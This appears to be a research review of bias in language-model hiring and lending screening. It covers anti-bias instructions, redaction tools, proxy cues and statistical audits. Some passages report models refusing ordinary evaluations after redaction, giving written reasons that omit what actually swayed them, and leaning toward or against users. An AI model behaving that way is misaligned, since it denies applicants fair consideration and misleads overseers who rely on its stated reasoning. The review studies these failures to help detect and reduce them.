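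Meta's description mentions the value of varied backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minority applicants. Karvonen and Marks therefore deleted every phrase about diversity and ran the three commercial models again. The gaps stayed about the same size. A description of Palantir, with the job in Texas, also produced gaps in favour of Black and female applicants.

Asking for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer seemed to solve the problem only when the prompt set no limit on interviews. The prompt with a limit said that the firm could interview only 10 of more than 200 applicants and should accept only those in about the top 10%. The table shows averages over the four instructions for two of the models. A positive gap means the model accepted Black applicants more often.

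| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash: accepted | Gemini 2.5 Flash: race gap (points) | GPT-4o: accepted | GPT-4o: race gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 0 | 75% | +1 |
| With Meta's details | 49% | +8 | 59% | +7 |
| With Meta's details and reasoning | 87% | 0 | 80% | +4 |
| With Meta's details, reasoning and "top 10%" | 47% | +7 | 20% | +5 |

Karvonen and Marks say the gap disappeared once the models gave reasons, which is true of Gemini but less clearly true of GPT-4o. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the "top 10%" limit, so they used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the prompts with reasoning, and Claude's results don't isolate the effect of reasoning. The written reasons never mentioned race or gender, even when the gap returned.

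The acceptance rates may explain part of this. If a model accepts almost nine files in ten, most are well above its threshold, so a slight preference for one group changes few answers. The same preference changes more answers if the model accepts about half, because more files are close to the threshold. Gemini's gap appeared in the two conditions where it accepted about half the applicants. An employer who tests an instruction on strong résumés could therefore find no gap, but get one when using the same prompt to fill a competitive job.

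Acceptance rates don't fully explain the race gaps. With the short prompt and the stern legal warning, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 82% of applicants and had a race gap of 1.4 points. With Meta's details and the request to check for hidden assumptions, it again accepted 82%, but the gap was 7.5 points. The company details, the different instruction or both must have affected the gap without changing the overall acceptance rate.

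None of the four instructions worked best for every model. With Meta's details, the warning reduced Mistral's race gap to 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 with the other three instructions. But Gemini's gap was 11 points with the warning and 6 with the short reminder of the law. Each figure comes from roughly 220 to 240 files per racial group, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

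The researchers also report no results without an anti-bias instruction, so their experiment shows that gaps can exist despite an instruction, but not how large they would have been without it. Mistral's 11% could be what remained of a much larger gap, or the instructions might have had no effect. The instructions may also have done little to keep the gaps small in the short prompts. Veldanda and colleagues found no significant race or gender gaps without such an instruction, although they used older models and a different question.

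### How far the answers move from the blinded baseline

Answers can be similar across groups and still be far from the blinded baseline. To measure this distance, Christian and Mazor rewrote 65 of Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios as fixed templates and filled each with every combination of two genders and four racial groups, making 520 prompts. They compared each answer with the blinded baseline for the same scenario.

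The two models tested were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table shows the average distance in logits from the blinded baseline, regardless of direction.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate by race or gender | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know race and gender | 5.46 | 9.24 |

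Every instruction moved the answers further from the baseline. The request that described blindness most exactly did worst.

The logits here are values of $r$, the raw score for "yes" minus the raw score for "no". Adding 1 to $r$ multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7. A change of 1.34 therefore multiplies or divides the odds by about 4, and a change of 5.46 by about 235. If the blinded model gave "yes" a 50% chance, an increase of 1.34 would raise that to 79%, and an increase of 5.46 to over 99%.

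GPT-4.1's distances are larger than Qwen's, but it didn't necessarily change more decisions, because its answers may have started further from the threshold.

The gap between groups can shrink while this distance grows. Suppose the blinded response for an applicant is −1, a 27% chance of a "yes". When the model can see race, the response stays at −1 for a white applicant but rises to 0, or 50%, for a Black one. The gap is 1 and the average distance from the baseline is 0.5. If the employer then tells the model to ignore race and the response becomes 2 for both applicants, an 88% chance, the gap falls to zero but the average distance rises to 3. The instruction would appear completely successful on a paired test, although the model now favours two applicants it would probably have rejected if blind.

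The three instructions reduced the differences between groups but did not remove them. Both models still significantly favoured Black people under every instruction. Qwen's preference for women, however, grew slightly when Christian and Mazor told it to ignore gender or to decide as if it didn't know. On average, Qwen's answers also moved towards "yes" under all three instructions, and GPT-4.1's did when it was told to ignore race and gender. Telling a model to decide as if it didn't know was especially likely to produce a "yes" where the blinded model would have said "no".

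How much this matters depends on how the employer uses the answers. An equal shift for everyone would leave a ranking unchanged, but it would increase the number of interviews at a firm that interviews everyone who gets a "yes". Each of the 65 scenarios describes one person facing one decision, so the experiment can't show whether an instruction would also change the ranking of several applicants for the same job.

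Giving the models a redacted version within the same conversation didn't solve the problem. The researchers showed each model the full scenario, asked it to remove race and gender, and inserted a correct redaction as though the model had written it. They then asked it to imagine it had never seen the original and to answer only the redacted version. The differences between groups were no longer statistically significant, but the average distance from the baseline was 3.81 for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1. Qwen's answers moved towards "no" this time, while GPT-4.1's moved towards "yes".

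### Asking a fresh copy of the model

As a remedy, Christian and Mazor propose letting the model consult a copy of itself that has not seen the conversation. They gave both models a tool for sending a prompt to such a copy and reading its reply. In Washington's case, the screener could write a version of her file without her name, send it to the copy, and use the copy's answer as its own. The researchers first observed whether the models would do this without being told to use the tool.

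| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B: used the tool | Qwen2.5-7B: calls with gendered pronouns | GPT-4.1: used the tool | GPT-4.1: calls with gendered pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 3% | – |
| Do not discriminate | 1% | – | 0% | – |
| Ignore | 30% | 78% | 24% | 33% |
| Decide as if you didn't know | 8% | 65% | 35% | 18% |

The models rarely used the tool unless the prompt asked them to ignore the attributes or imagine not knowing them. Telling them not to discriminate had almost no effect on their use of it, perhaps because that request doesn't suggest that they should do without any information.

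When the models did use the tool, the redaction often failed. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these calls, but it sometimes left in "he" or "she". Qwen left in pronouns in most of its calls and sometimes stated race or gender outright. When told to ignore both attributes, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in 24% of cases and avoided gendered pronouns in about two-thirds of those, so only about 16% of its decisions drew on a copy that could not tell the person's gender from a pronoun. Some calls also described the person but left out the question, even though the copy could not see the earlier conversation.

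To see what would happen if the tool worked properly, the researchers wrote the exchange themselves. Each model saw the scenario, a correctly redacted call and a "yes" or "no" from the copy before giving its own answer. Both models usually repeated the copy's answer. Their responses were closer to the blinded baseline than with no instruction, and they no longer significantly favoured any group. The models can therefore make good use of a blinded answer, but this test doesn't show that they can reliably obtain one themselves.

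A model can also reject the copy's answer. Christian and Mazor ran a similar experiment on disputes, such as an argument between roommates about cleaning, and redacted which side the user was on. Qwen followed the copy's answer in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. Both followed it more often when it favoured the user. Any disagreement is at least visible, because anyone can read the model's message to the copy, the copy's reply and the model's final answer.

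An employer could get the same benefit more simply by redacting each file with separate software and sending the model only the redacted version. Having the model do the redaction might help when documents vary, since the model can work out which details to remove from each one. But this takes at least one more run of the model per file, and the employer would still need to check the redactions.

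Either method would leave indirect cues in place. The 65 scenarios contained none, but Washington's redacted file would still include Howard University and 1994, which a fresh copy of the model could use to infer race and age.

### Why an instruction can move the answers

The simplest explanation is that an instruction can't delete information the model has already read. The experiment with a redacted version in the same conversation supports this, because both models could read the redacted text and still didn't answer like a blinded model. But this explains only why race and gender still affect the answers, not why the distances from the baseline grew. If the instructions had merely failed, those distances would have stayed at 1.34 and 3.85 logits.

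Models may also overcorrect. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by an average of 0.67 logits without an instruction. When asked what it would have decided without knowing race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95. The overcorrection is clearer in the dispute experiment, where GPT-4.1 initially favoured the user by 9.34 logits on average. After an instruction not to be biased in the user's favour, it leaned against the user by 5.94.

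Overcorrection is a less convincing explanation for the hiring gaps in favour of Black and female applicants. Gaebler and colleagues found similar preferences without telling the models to avoid bias, as did Gao and colleagues for most of the newer models they tested. The models that Karvonen and Marks used may therefore have had these preferences without any such instruction. In Tamkin and colleagues' experiment, instructions reduced a preference for non-white people, whereas they should have increased it if mentioning discrimination always made models favour minorities.

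Finally, an instruction may change how readily the model accepts any applicant. With Meta's details in the prompt, Karvonen and Marks found that Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 59% of applicants after the short reminder of the law but 82% after the request to check for hidden assumptions. That request tells the model to question whether a missing requirement is necessary, so more acceptances would make sense. But Gemini did the opposite, accepting 63% after the reminder and 43% after the request. An employer who changes the anti-bias wording could therefore change the number of interviews by a large and unpredictable amount.

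A general shift fits Christian and Mazor's results best. The differences between groups mostly shrank while the distances from the baseline grew, so much of the movement must have been common to all groups. Overcorrection can still occur in individual scenarios, as it did with the scholarship, but it alone would not move men and women, or Black and white people, in the same direction.

Some of this shift may have nothing to do with race or gender. The instructed prompts revealed the attributes, but they also contained an anti-bias instruction that the blinded prompts lacked. Tamkin and colleagues found that changes in the style of a question, such as more emotional wording, could alter the differences between groups about as much as switching from one instruction to another. One could test for this by adding "ignore race and gender" to a file that mentions neither. If the answer still moved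 by several logits, the cause would be the instruction itself rather than anything about the applicant.

### Instructions and indirect cues

In most of these experiments, the instruction is easy to apply because the prompt states the person's race or gender or signals it with a distinctive name. The model can connect the word "race" in the instruction with the word "Black" in the file. It is less clear how a model told to ignore race should treat a person's college or neighbourhood, which may indicate race but also provide relevant information.

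Karvonen and Marks tested one indirect cue. They removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network, using Howard and Morehouse to signal a Black applicant and Georgetown and Emory to signal a white one. When the prompt included details about Meta and an anti-bias instruction, four open models accepted the Howard and Morehouse applicants more often, by about 2 to 8 percentage points on average. The longest instruction told the models not to make assumptions based on "names, affiliations, or identity signals", which seems to cover alumni networks. It worked no better than the others, and with Gemma-3 12B it produced the largest gap of the four instructions, at 10 points.

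Bowen and colleagues found racial gaps when they replaced the borrower's stated race with a name or with a city that had a larger or smaller Black population. But they tested the instruction to "use no bias" on applications that stated race. The instruction worked on those applications, but that doesn't show it would close a gap caused by a city, which is the more realistic problem for a lender that keeps race out of the file.

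An instruction may also fail because it tells the model to ignore the wrong thing, as in Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiment with salary advice, where the topic of conversation mattered more than the user's characteristics. An employer could instead tell the model to ignore specific cues, such as dialect or the name of the college. This might work better, but the employer would have to know which cues matter, and the model would also ignore any relevant information in them.

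There is even less evidence on age. Tamkin and colleagues included age but stated it as a number. Christian and Mazor left it out because it made many scenarios absurd, such as a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher. Karvonen and Marks did not vary it. Bowen and colleagues found worse recommendations for older borrowers but focused their test of the instruction on race. These experiments provide little evidence on whether "ignore age" would stop a model from penalising Washington for her 1994 degree.

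The tested models are also no longer new. Even Christian and Mazor's January 2026 paper tested GPT-4.1 (2025) and Qwen2.5-7B (2024). Newer models may follow such instructions better or respond differently to the same words. An employer can test its own model by running its prompt with and without the instruction, using borderline applicants, the actual company description and the usual limit on interviews.

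## What happens when names and other identifiers are removed

Redaction removes some of the cues that stay in the file when a model is only told to ignore race, gender or age. If the name is the only cue, deleting it closes the gap in decisions between groups, but models can often still infer gender or ethnicity from other details. It is less certain whether these inferences change decisions.

### What redaction tools delete

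Most redaction tools mainly hide contact details. The hiring platform Workable hides an applicant's name, photograph, address, phone number and social media profiles during early screening, but not a name signed at the end of a cover letter. Teamtailor's *Anonymous candidates* lists the name, email address, phone number and images as hidden. Workday's *Masking Candidate Data* lists names, email and physical addresses, and residential status. None of the three lists languages, clubs, volunteering or hobbies, and none changes the applicant's writing style.

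Privacy Filter, a general-purpose tool from OpenAI, masks eight kinds of detail: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI warns that it is "not an anonymization tool". The tool isn't designed to mask "Howard University" in Lakisha Washington's file, because it fits none of the eight categories.

MeVitae, an add-on for the hiring platform Greenhouse, lets employers choose which of 29 kinds of detail to delete, including universities, dates, religion, nationality and hobbies. Languages, clubs and volunteering are not on the list.

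Removal tools also miss some of the details they are designed to find. On a standard test, Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal details. If it had an independent 98% chance of catching each mention of a name, about 18% of files with ten mentions would still contain the name.

Some of these settings only hide details from human recruiters. Workday's, for example, removes a user's permission to view certain fields. An employer who also uses a language model needs to check that the model receives the redacted version.

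### When the name is the only cue

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models rate 60 résumés on a scale of 1 to 10, using the standard Japanese résumé format and 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. When the models were told to disregard the name and gender, the gap was 0.14 points, which was not a significant reduction.

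When the researchers replaced the names using Privacy Filter, the gap almost vanished. This was bound to happen, because they had varied only the name, so the male and female versions became the same text. The result therefore confirms only that the name caused the gap. (Even at temperature zero, the models gave the identical texts different scores in 17% of pairs, so some differences in any paired test are noise.)

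Redaction also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the files in which a placeholder had replaced the name. The researchers attribute the refusals to its safety filter. An employer whose software treated a refusal as a rejection would turn away those applicants because their names had been redacted.

### Languages, clubs and hobbies in Singapore

Tan and colleagues tested how models respond to the details that redaction usually leaves in. They collected 100 descriptions of jobs in Singapore, excluding any that required a particular language, and had a model write one résumé for each. They then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding a section on languages, school or university activities, volunteering and hobbies. Each version suggested one of four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and one of two genders, with five versions of each combination. For example, one Chinese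 male version listed Mandarin, a robotics club and building computers, and one Malay female version listed Malay, traditional dance and performing at weddings. The qualifications and work history stayed the same across versions, and none of the 4,100 résumés, including the 100 originals, had a name.

The researchers first asked 18 models to identify each applicant's gender and ethnicity. They measured recoverability by F1, which combines precision and recall. For the Malay group, precision $P$ is the share of résumés labelled Malay that are Malay, and recall $R$ is the share of Malay résumés that the model labels Malay:

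$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a model labels 50 résumés as Malay, is right about 45 and misses 15 other Malay résumés, its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.82. The average F1 across groups ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender, depending on the model.

These scores are close to perfect, but the models were told to make a "best guess based on stereotypes" and given the example of a Caucasian man who knew Italian and Spanish and played rugby. The cues were also obvious to people. In Singapore, 32 volunteers who saw the whole section scored 0.96 for gender and 1.00 for ethnicity.

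To find out which details mattered, Tan and colleagues deleted them in stages. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Details left in the résumé | Ethnicity F1 | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
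| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity, while identifying gender depended on activities, volunteering and hobbies. Ethnicity recovery fell to 0.130 when the researchers deleted languages, but they always deleted languages last, when nothing else was left. The drop therefore doesn't show that deleting languages alone would hide ethnicity. They didn't test a résumé that mentioned volunteering at a mosque but no languages.

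The models then judged the applicants in two ways. In direct comparisons, they saw the original résumé and the version with the added section, in both orders, and chose one for the same job or declared a tie. The table shows how often the version with the added section won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Type of occupation | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
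| Mostly female | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Mixed | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

In the other test, the models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers recorded how often each group reached the top score for a job. The gap between the most and least successful of the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in the comparisons and 6.3 in the top-score test. Chinese men ranked highest overall in both. Indian applicants ranked lowest in the comparisons, and Malay women ranked lowest in the top-score test. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups in the top-score test.

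Asking models for two or three sentences of reasons before the answer did not reliably reduce the gap. The average gap rose to 7.2 points in both tests, but about half the models improved and half got worse, which is too inconsistent to show that giving reasons increases bias.

### Whether ethnicity caused the gaps

The résumés with the added section beat the originals for every ethnic group, probably because the originals had no such section. Tan and colleagues left it out of the originals because almost any hobby has some social association. A win rate above 50% may therefore only mean that the model tends to pick fuller résumés, so the differences between groups are more informative.

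Leadership posts could also explain those differences. The activities included posts such as captain, president or sergeant in seven of the ten Chinese versions and three of the ten Caucasian ones, but in only one Indian version and no Malay ones. An employer could reasonably value leadership, and the groups with more of these posts did better. Tan and colleagues argue that relevance to the job can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese versions did best in all three types of occupation, but leadership would help in all three.

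A further test avoids this problem. For 98 of the jobs, the researchers added only a line listing languages and gave the résumés to four models. All four chose the Chinese version most often, at a rate between 0.8 and 13.3 percentage points above that of the lowest group. GPT-5 mini had the largest gap. Against a résumé with no languages line, it chose the Chinese version 89% of the time, but it also chose its least favoured group's version about 76% of the time, so most of its preference was for listing languages at all. Mandarin may also be useful in a city where 74% of residents are Chinese, even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it.

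The experiment shows that details left after redaction can change a model's choice, but only part of the gap is good evidence of proxy use. It can't show how often this happens to real applicants, because Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details. They describe the results as a stress test, not an estimate of discrimination rates.

### Deleting languages as well

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether deleting languages from résumés would have been enough. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, all listing English as the only language. Other details, ranging from explicit to subtle, suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background.

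Nine open models, which could also answer "Cannot determine", identified the intended group 75.7% of the time on average. Every model was always right when the cues were explicit, but accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% when they were subtle. Redaction can therefore hide ethnicity better from some models than from others.

The models made little use of this information. Any shared difference between the scores of minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Most models also shortlisted everyone, but the résumés met all the essential requirements, so the yes/no test provides little evidence about how the models treat borderline applicants.

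Chen and Xiao also found that the form of a comparison can create a gap. When they forced the models to choose between two résumés, minority applicants appeared to be selected only 39% as often as Anglo ones. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the gap disappeared. Forced choice doesn't explain Tan and colleagues' results, because their study allowed ties. Tan and colleagues' top-score test may partly explain why the two studies' results differ, since it counts missing the top score by one point as a complete loss, while an average score would hardly change.

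### Gender in ordinary wording

The strongest evidence from real résumés concerns gender. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) used 709,000 résumés from eight American IT firms, with self-reported gender. They matched men and women with similar experience, education and skills, then trained classifiers to predict gender from the résumés, deleting more of the text each time. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a random man's résumé as more likely to be a man's than a random woman's résumé. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

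| Deleted from the résumé | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Simple word-based model | 0.85 |
| Names and contact details | Simple word-based model | 0.78 |
| Also words such as "waitress" | Simple word-based model | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Simple word-based model | 0.75 |
| The same as the previous row | BigBird, an early language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most predictive features | BigBird | 0.72 |
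| Also the next 30,000 | BigBird | 0.54 |

Deleting hobbies made almost no difference, but hobbies were an important cue to gender in Tan and colleagues' résumés. This suggests that tests using stereotypical hobbies overstate how much ordinary ones reveal. BigBird recovered more information about gender than the simple model did from the same text, perhaps because it could also use context and style. Its most predictive words included "forklift" and "sergeant" for men and "ballet" and "receptionist" for women, but also less obvious ones such as "technically" and "collaboratively". In *Professional Presentation and Projected Power* (2022), classifiers could still detect gender in 1,800 real American CVs after pronouns and the names of people and organisations were removed.

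A language model can also add cues that the applicant never wrote. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models turn each of 30 real German job-matching profiles into résumés under 40 different names. The names were split evenly between male and female, and between German and Turkish. The researchers then deleted the names and personal details, replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, and trained a simple classifier to recover the gender and ethnicity of the deleted name.

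| Model that wrote the résumés | Gender accuracy | Ethnicity accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifiers relied on between five and eleven words on average. The best clue was *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist, which all three models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used the gendered word *Fachmann*, and Gemini more often used *Profi* ("pro"). Some of the signal remained because the researchers changed *Fachmann* to "Fach-mann/-frau" but left *Fachkraft* unchanged. Replacing both with the same word would have removed that clue.

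The low ethnicity scores are compatible with the results from Singapore because Tan and colleagues added cues to ethnicity, whereas the German experiment tested whether a Turkish name changed how a model described the same person. A real applicant might also list Turkish as a first language or belong to a Turkish association.

Both the American and German studies trained classifiers to detect gender. An ordinary screening model may not detect the same patterns, and neither study shows that they would affect its decisions. Still, an employer who has a model rewrite or summarise résumés should delete the names first. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly a million model-written summaries and found that changing the name left the facts largely the same but slightly changed the evaluative language.

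### What deletion costs

Deleting more text hides more cues, but it also removes evidence about the applicant's suitability. Parasurama and Sedoc measured this trade-off by training a second model to predict which applicants had received a callback. They could reduce the AUROC for predicting gender to about 0.7 without making the callback predictions worse. Further reductions did make them worse, and the callback model was useless by the time gender was almost unrecoverable.

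The exact point is uncertain because the researchers did not retrain either model after deleting text. Retraining might have helped the gender classifier find other clues and the screening model make better use of what remained. Callbacks are also an imperfect measure of suitability. If recruiters had favoured men, hiding gender would make their decisions harder to predict even if it removed nothing relevant to the job.

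A language skill listed on a résumé can indicate an applicant's race and also be needed for the job. Suppose 100 people apply to a call centre where many customers speak only Mandarin. Of the 60 Chinese applicants, 48 speak it, compared with 4 of the other 40. An applicant who lists Mandarin is therefore 92% likely to be Chinese, compared with 25% for one who doesn't. If the employer deletes that line and the applicants are otherwise equal, only about half of those chosen will be able to do the job.

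Replacing the line with "Meets the language requirement: yes" would hide any other languages but reveal just as much about ethnicity as "Mandarin" did. A better method is to check the requirement separately, then send the model only the 52 qualified applicants, without the languages line. The model can no longer use that line to distinguish the 4 non-Chinese applicants from the 48 Chinese ones. The requirement still excludes 90% of the non-Chinese applicants and 20% of the Chinese ones, so the employer needs to be sure the job calls for Mandarin.

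This works well for requirements that an applicant either meets or doesn't. It works less well for experience, where more may be better. If the model were told only that Washington had at least five years of relevant work, it could not distinguish her from someone with exactly five, even if she had 30.

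## Tests that detect proxy use from inputs, outputs and stated reasons

An auditor who can't see a model's activations can examine the files it receives, the decisions it returns and the reasoning it writes. Tests of the files can show that they carry information about a protected attribute and suggest how accurately a model could recover it. Paired tests can show that a cue changes decisions. Written reasoning sometimes reveals that a model has inferred an attribute without being asked, but it can leave out something that affected the answer.

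### Testing what a variable reveals

Lenders commonly check variables before using them in a credit model. According to interviews that Sharma cites, lenders often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists, and regulators give them little guidance on where to draw the lines. Sharma's November 2026 paper proposes a numerical test instead. Sharma works for Upstart, an American AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on the methods.

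The test divides a variable into ranges, for example ten ranges with equal numbers of people, and finds the group's share of the people in each. It flags the variable if the largest share reaches a threshold $T$:

$$T=\frac{Bp}{1-p+Bp}$$

Here $p$ is the group's share of all applicants. $B$ is the Bayes factor that the lender requires, or how many times more common the range must be inside the group than outside it. With $B$ set to 19, the thresholds are as follows:

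| Group's share of applicants | Threshold $T$ | Bayes factor needed to reach a fixed threshold of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37% | 614 |
| 50% | 95% | 19 |
| 80% | 99% | 4.75 |

The last column shows the problem with using one threshold for every group. A lender that flagged a variable only when 95% of the people in some range of its values belonged to one group would need far stronger evidence to protect a small minority than to protect a majority. Lowering the threshold for small groups fixes this, but then most people in a flagged range may be outside the group. For a 3% minority, a range in which 40% of people are members would be flagged.

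Sharma lets the lender choose $B$, and suggests comparing variables with ones that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. A lender could therefore set $B$ high enough that the variables it wants to keep pass the test. An outside auditor would need to know which value the lender chose and why.

Many lenders look at correlation, which measures whether the group's share tends to rise or fall across a variable's whole range. It can miss a narrow range where the group is concentrated. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 applicants belong to a group, and that the test divides applicants by income into ten ranges of 1,000 people. One range, close to the average income, contains 920 members, and each of the others contains 120. Members then earn about the same on average as everyone else, so the correlation is close to zero. The test still flags income, because members make up 92% of that one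 range, above the 83% threshold for a group of this size.

In Sharma's simulations of such a pocket, the correlation never rose above about 0.02, even when the group made up 91% of the most revealing range. Mutual information, another average measure, has a similar weakness. In the 1994 census data, being from the United States had higher mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander than being from China, India or Vietnam did, although each of those three countries is a much clearer sign of race.

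The result depends on how finely the lender divides the variable. With one person in each range, at least one range would always be 100% group members, and with a single range the test would measure only the group's overall share. Sharma recommends a cautious lower estimate of each share, so that a few unusual people in a small range do not trigger a flag.

Lenders often have to estimate race, which makes ranges made up mostly of one group look more mixed than they are. If an estimate gives every member of a group a 90% probability of belonging to it and everyone else 10%, a range that is 95% members will appear to be 86% members. Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold. The correction fails if the estimate uses the variable under test, so a lender that estimates race from surnames and addresses can't use the correction to test zip codes.

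### Adjusting a variable instead of deleting it

A lender that deletes a flagged variable also loses whatever it revealed about repayment. Sharma's alternative is to train a second program, the adjuster, to add a correction to each person's value. Training minimises this quantity:

$$M^2+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2$$

$M$ approximates the group's largest share in any range after the adjustment, $\delta_i$ is the correction for person $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the program penalises large corrections. The adjuster calculates each correction from the person's other variables. It needs data on group membership during training, but not when the lender scores a new applicant.

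Sharma tried this on 2018 census data from California, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. With $B$ set to 3, the test flagged education as a proxy for the category "some other race". People in this category made up about 12% of the sample but 29% of those without a high-school diploma. One version of the adjuster cut the largest share from 29% to 16% and kept 77% of the accuracy that education had added to the model. Adding enough random noise to cut the share to about 20% removed all of that gain.

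The test checks each variable separately, so it misses variables that reveal a group only in combination. For example, an applicant's school and the year they left it could each pass, even if together they show that the applicant attended when the school admitted only boys. Sharma acknowledges this limit and says lenders also need to check for unequal outcomes.

The adjuster does not solve this problem. It can calculate a useful correction only if the other variables jointly reveal who belongs to the group, and the lending model receives those variables too. A flexible enough model could therefore work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. The adjuster reduces what can be inferred from one variable alone, but not necessarily from the whole file.

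### From a variable to a whole file

For language models, Sharma suggests training a classifier to predict group membership from the entire text, which would take combinations of cues into account. If the classifier found that a text revealed the group, another program would rewrite the text before the model saw it, for example by turning a dialect into standard English. Sharma has not tested the idea, and notes that researchers have done little to check whether such rewriting preserves meaning.

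A classifier of this kind measures only how well it can recover the protected attribute, and another model might do better or worse. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out that in insurance, predicting a protected attribute from the other variables shows that proxy discrimination is possible, but does not measure how much occurs in a particular pricing model. An insurer can measure this by fitting the model with and without the attribute and comparing the other weights. In the earlier example of recruiters and postcodes, including the attribute would shrink the postcode's penalty from seven points to one. A language model has no single weight for a postcode, so an auditor has to look at its decisions.

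Asking a language model what it associates with a name is also not enough to show whether it uses the name as a proxy. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model may link a surname to an elite university without favouring people with that surname in a later decision.

### Counting the decisions that change

A paired test with yes/no answers has four possible results for each file. Suppose an employer submits 1,000 résumés twice, once with a Black name and once with a white one:

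| | White name: yes | White name: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Black name: yes** | 430 | 45 |
| **Black name: no** | 25 | 500 |

Black names received 475 yeses and white names 455, a gap of 2 percentage points. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 70 résumés whose answer changed with the name. If neither name had an advantage, each changed decision would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a coin, and about 35 would go each way. With $b$ and $c$ as the two counts of changed decisions, the test calculates:

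$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(45-25)^2}{70}\approx 5.7$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the gap is statistically significant. A 2-point gap between two unrelated groups of 1,000 applicants would have been far from significant. Pairing removes the differences between applicants, which would otherwise hide a small effect.

Karvonen and Marks used this test for their race and gender gaps. It detects only a preference that favors one group overall. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, many of GPT-oss-120b's decisions changed, but the changes were split almost evenly between white and Black names, so the test gives a value of only 0.5.

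Counting every changed decision as evidence of bias, regardless of direction, can overstate the bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they only rephrased one sentence. Most of the changes after the gender swap could therefore be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

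Yang and colleagues compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words. They applied this method to a medical data set on which earlier researchers had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect larger than that of a paraphrase. With the same method, they still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

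McNemar's test is less affected by this problem because changes caused by wording often cancel out, though they still make a real gap harder to detect. Counting yeses and noes also misses changes in confidence, so comparing the model's probabilities is more sensitive if the auditor can read them.

A small test can easily miss a gap. If the answer changes in 20% of pairs, a test of 200 résumés has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 8.9 points, and a test of 1,600 has the same chance of detecting a gap of 3.1 points. An employer who tests 200 résumés and finds no significant gap has not ruled out one of 5 points.

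### Searching for unexpected influences

These calculations come from Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, who automated the paired test so that researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Their pipeline searches for details that change a model's decisions but that the model rarely gives as a reason. It works as follows:

1. A program groups similar files and selects 30. A language model reads them and lists factors that might sway a decision, with one edit that would strengthen each factor and one that would weaken it. It doesn't see any decisions, so it can't choose factors that already seem to matter.
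2. Another language model makes both edits to every file. A third checks up to 100 of the resulting pairs for each factor and rejects the factor unless at least 75% of them change little else.
3. The model under test judges a sample of the original files and explains its decisions. The pipeline drops any factor that the model cites in more than 30% of its explanations.
4. The model then judges the edited pairs, starting with about 200 files and doubling the number at each stage. The pipeline applies McNemar's test to the decisions that changed, and again drops any factor that the model often cites.
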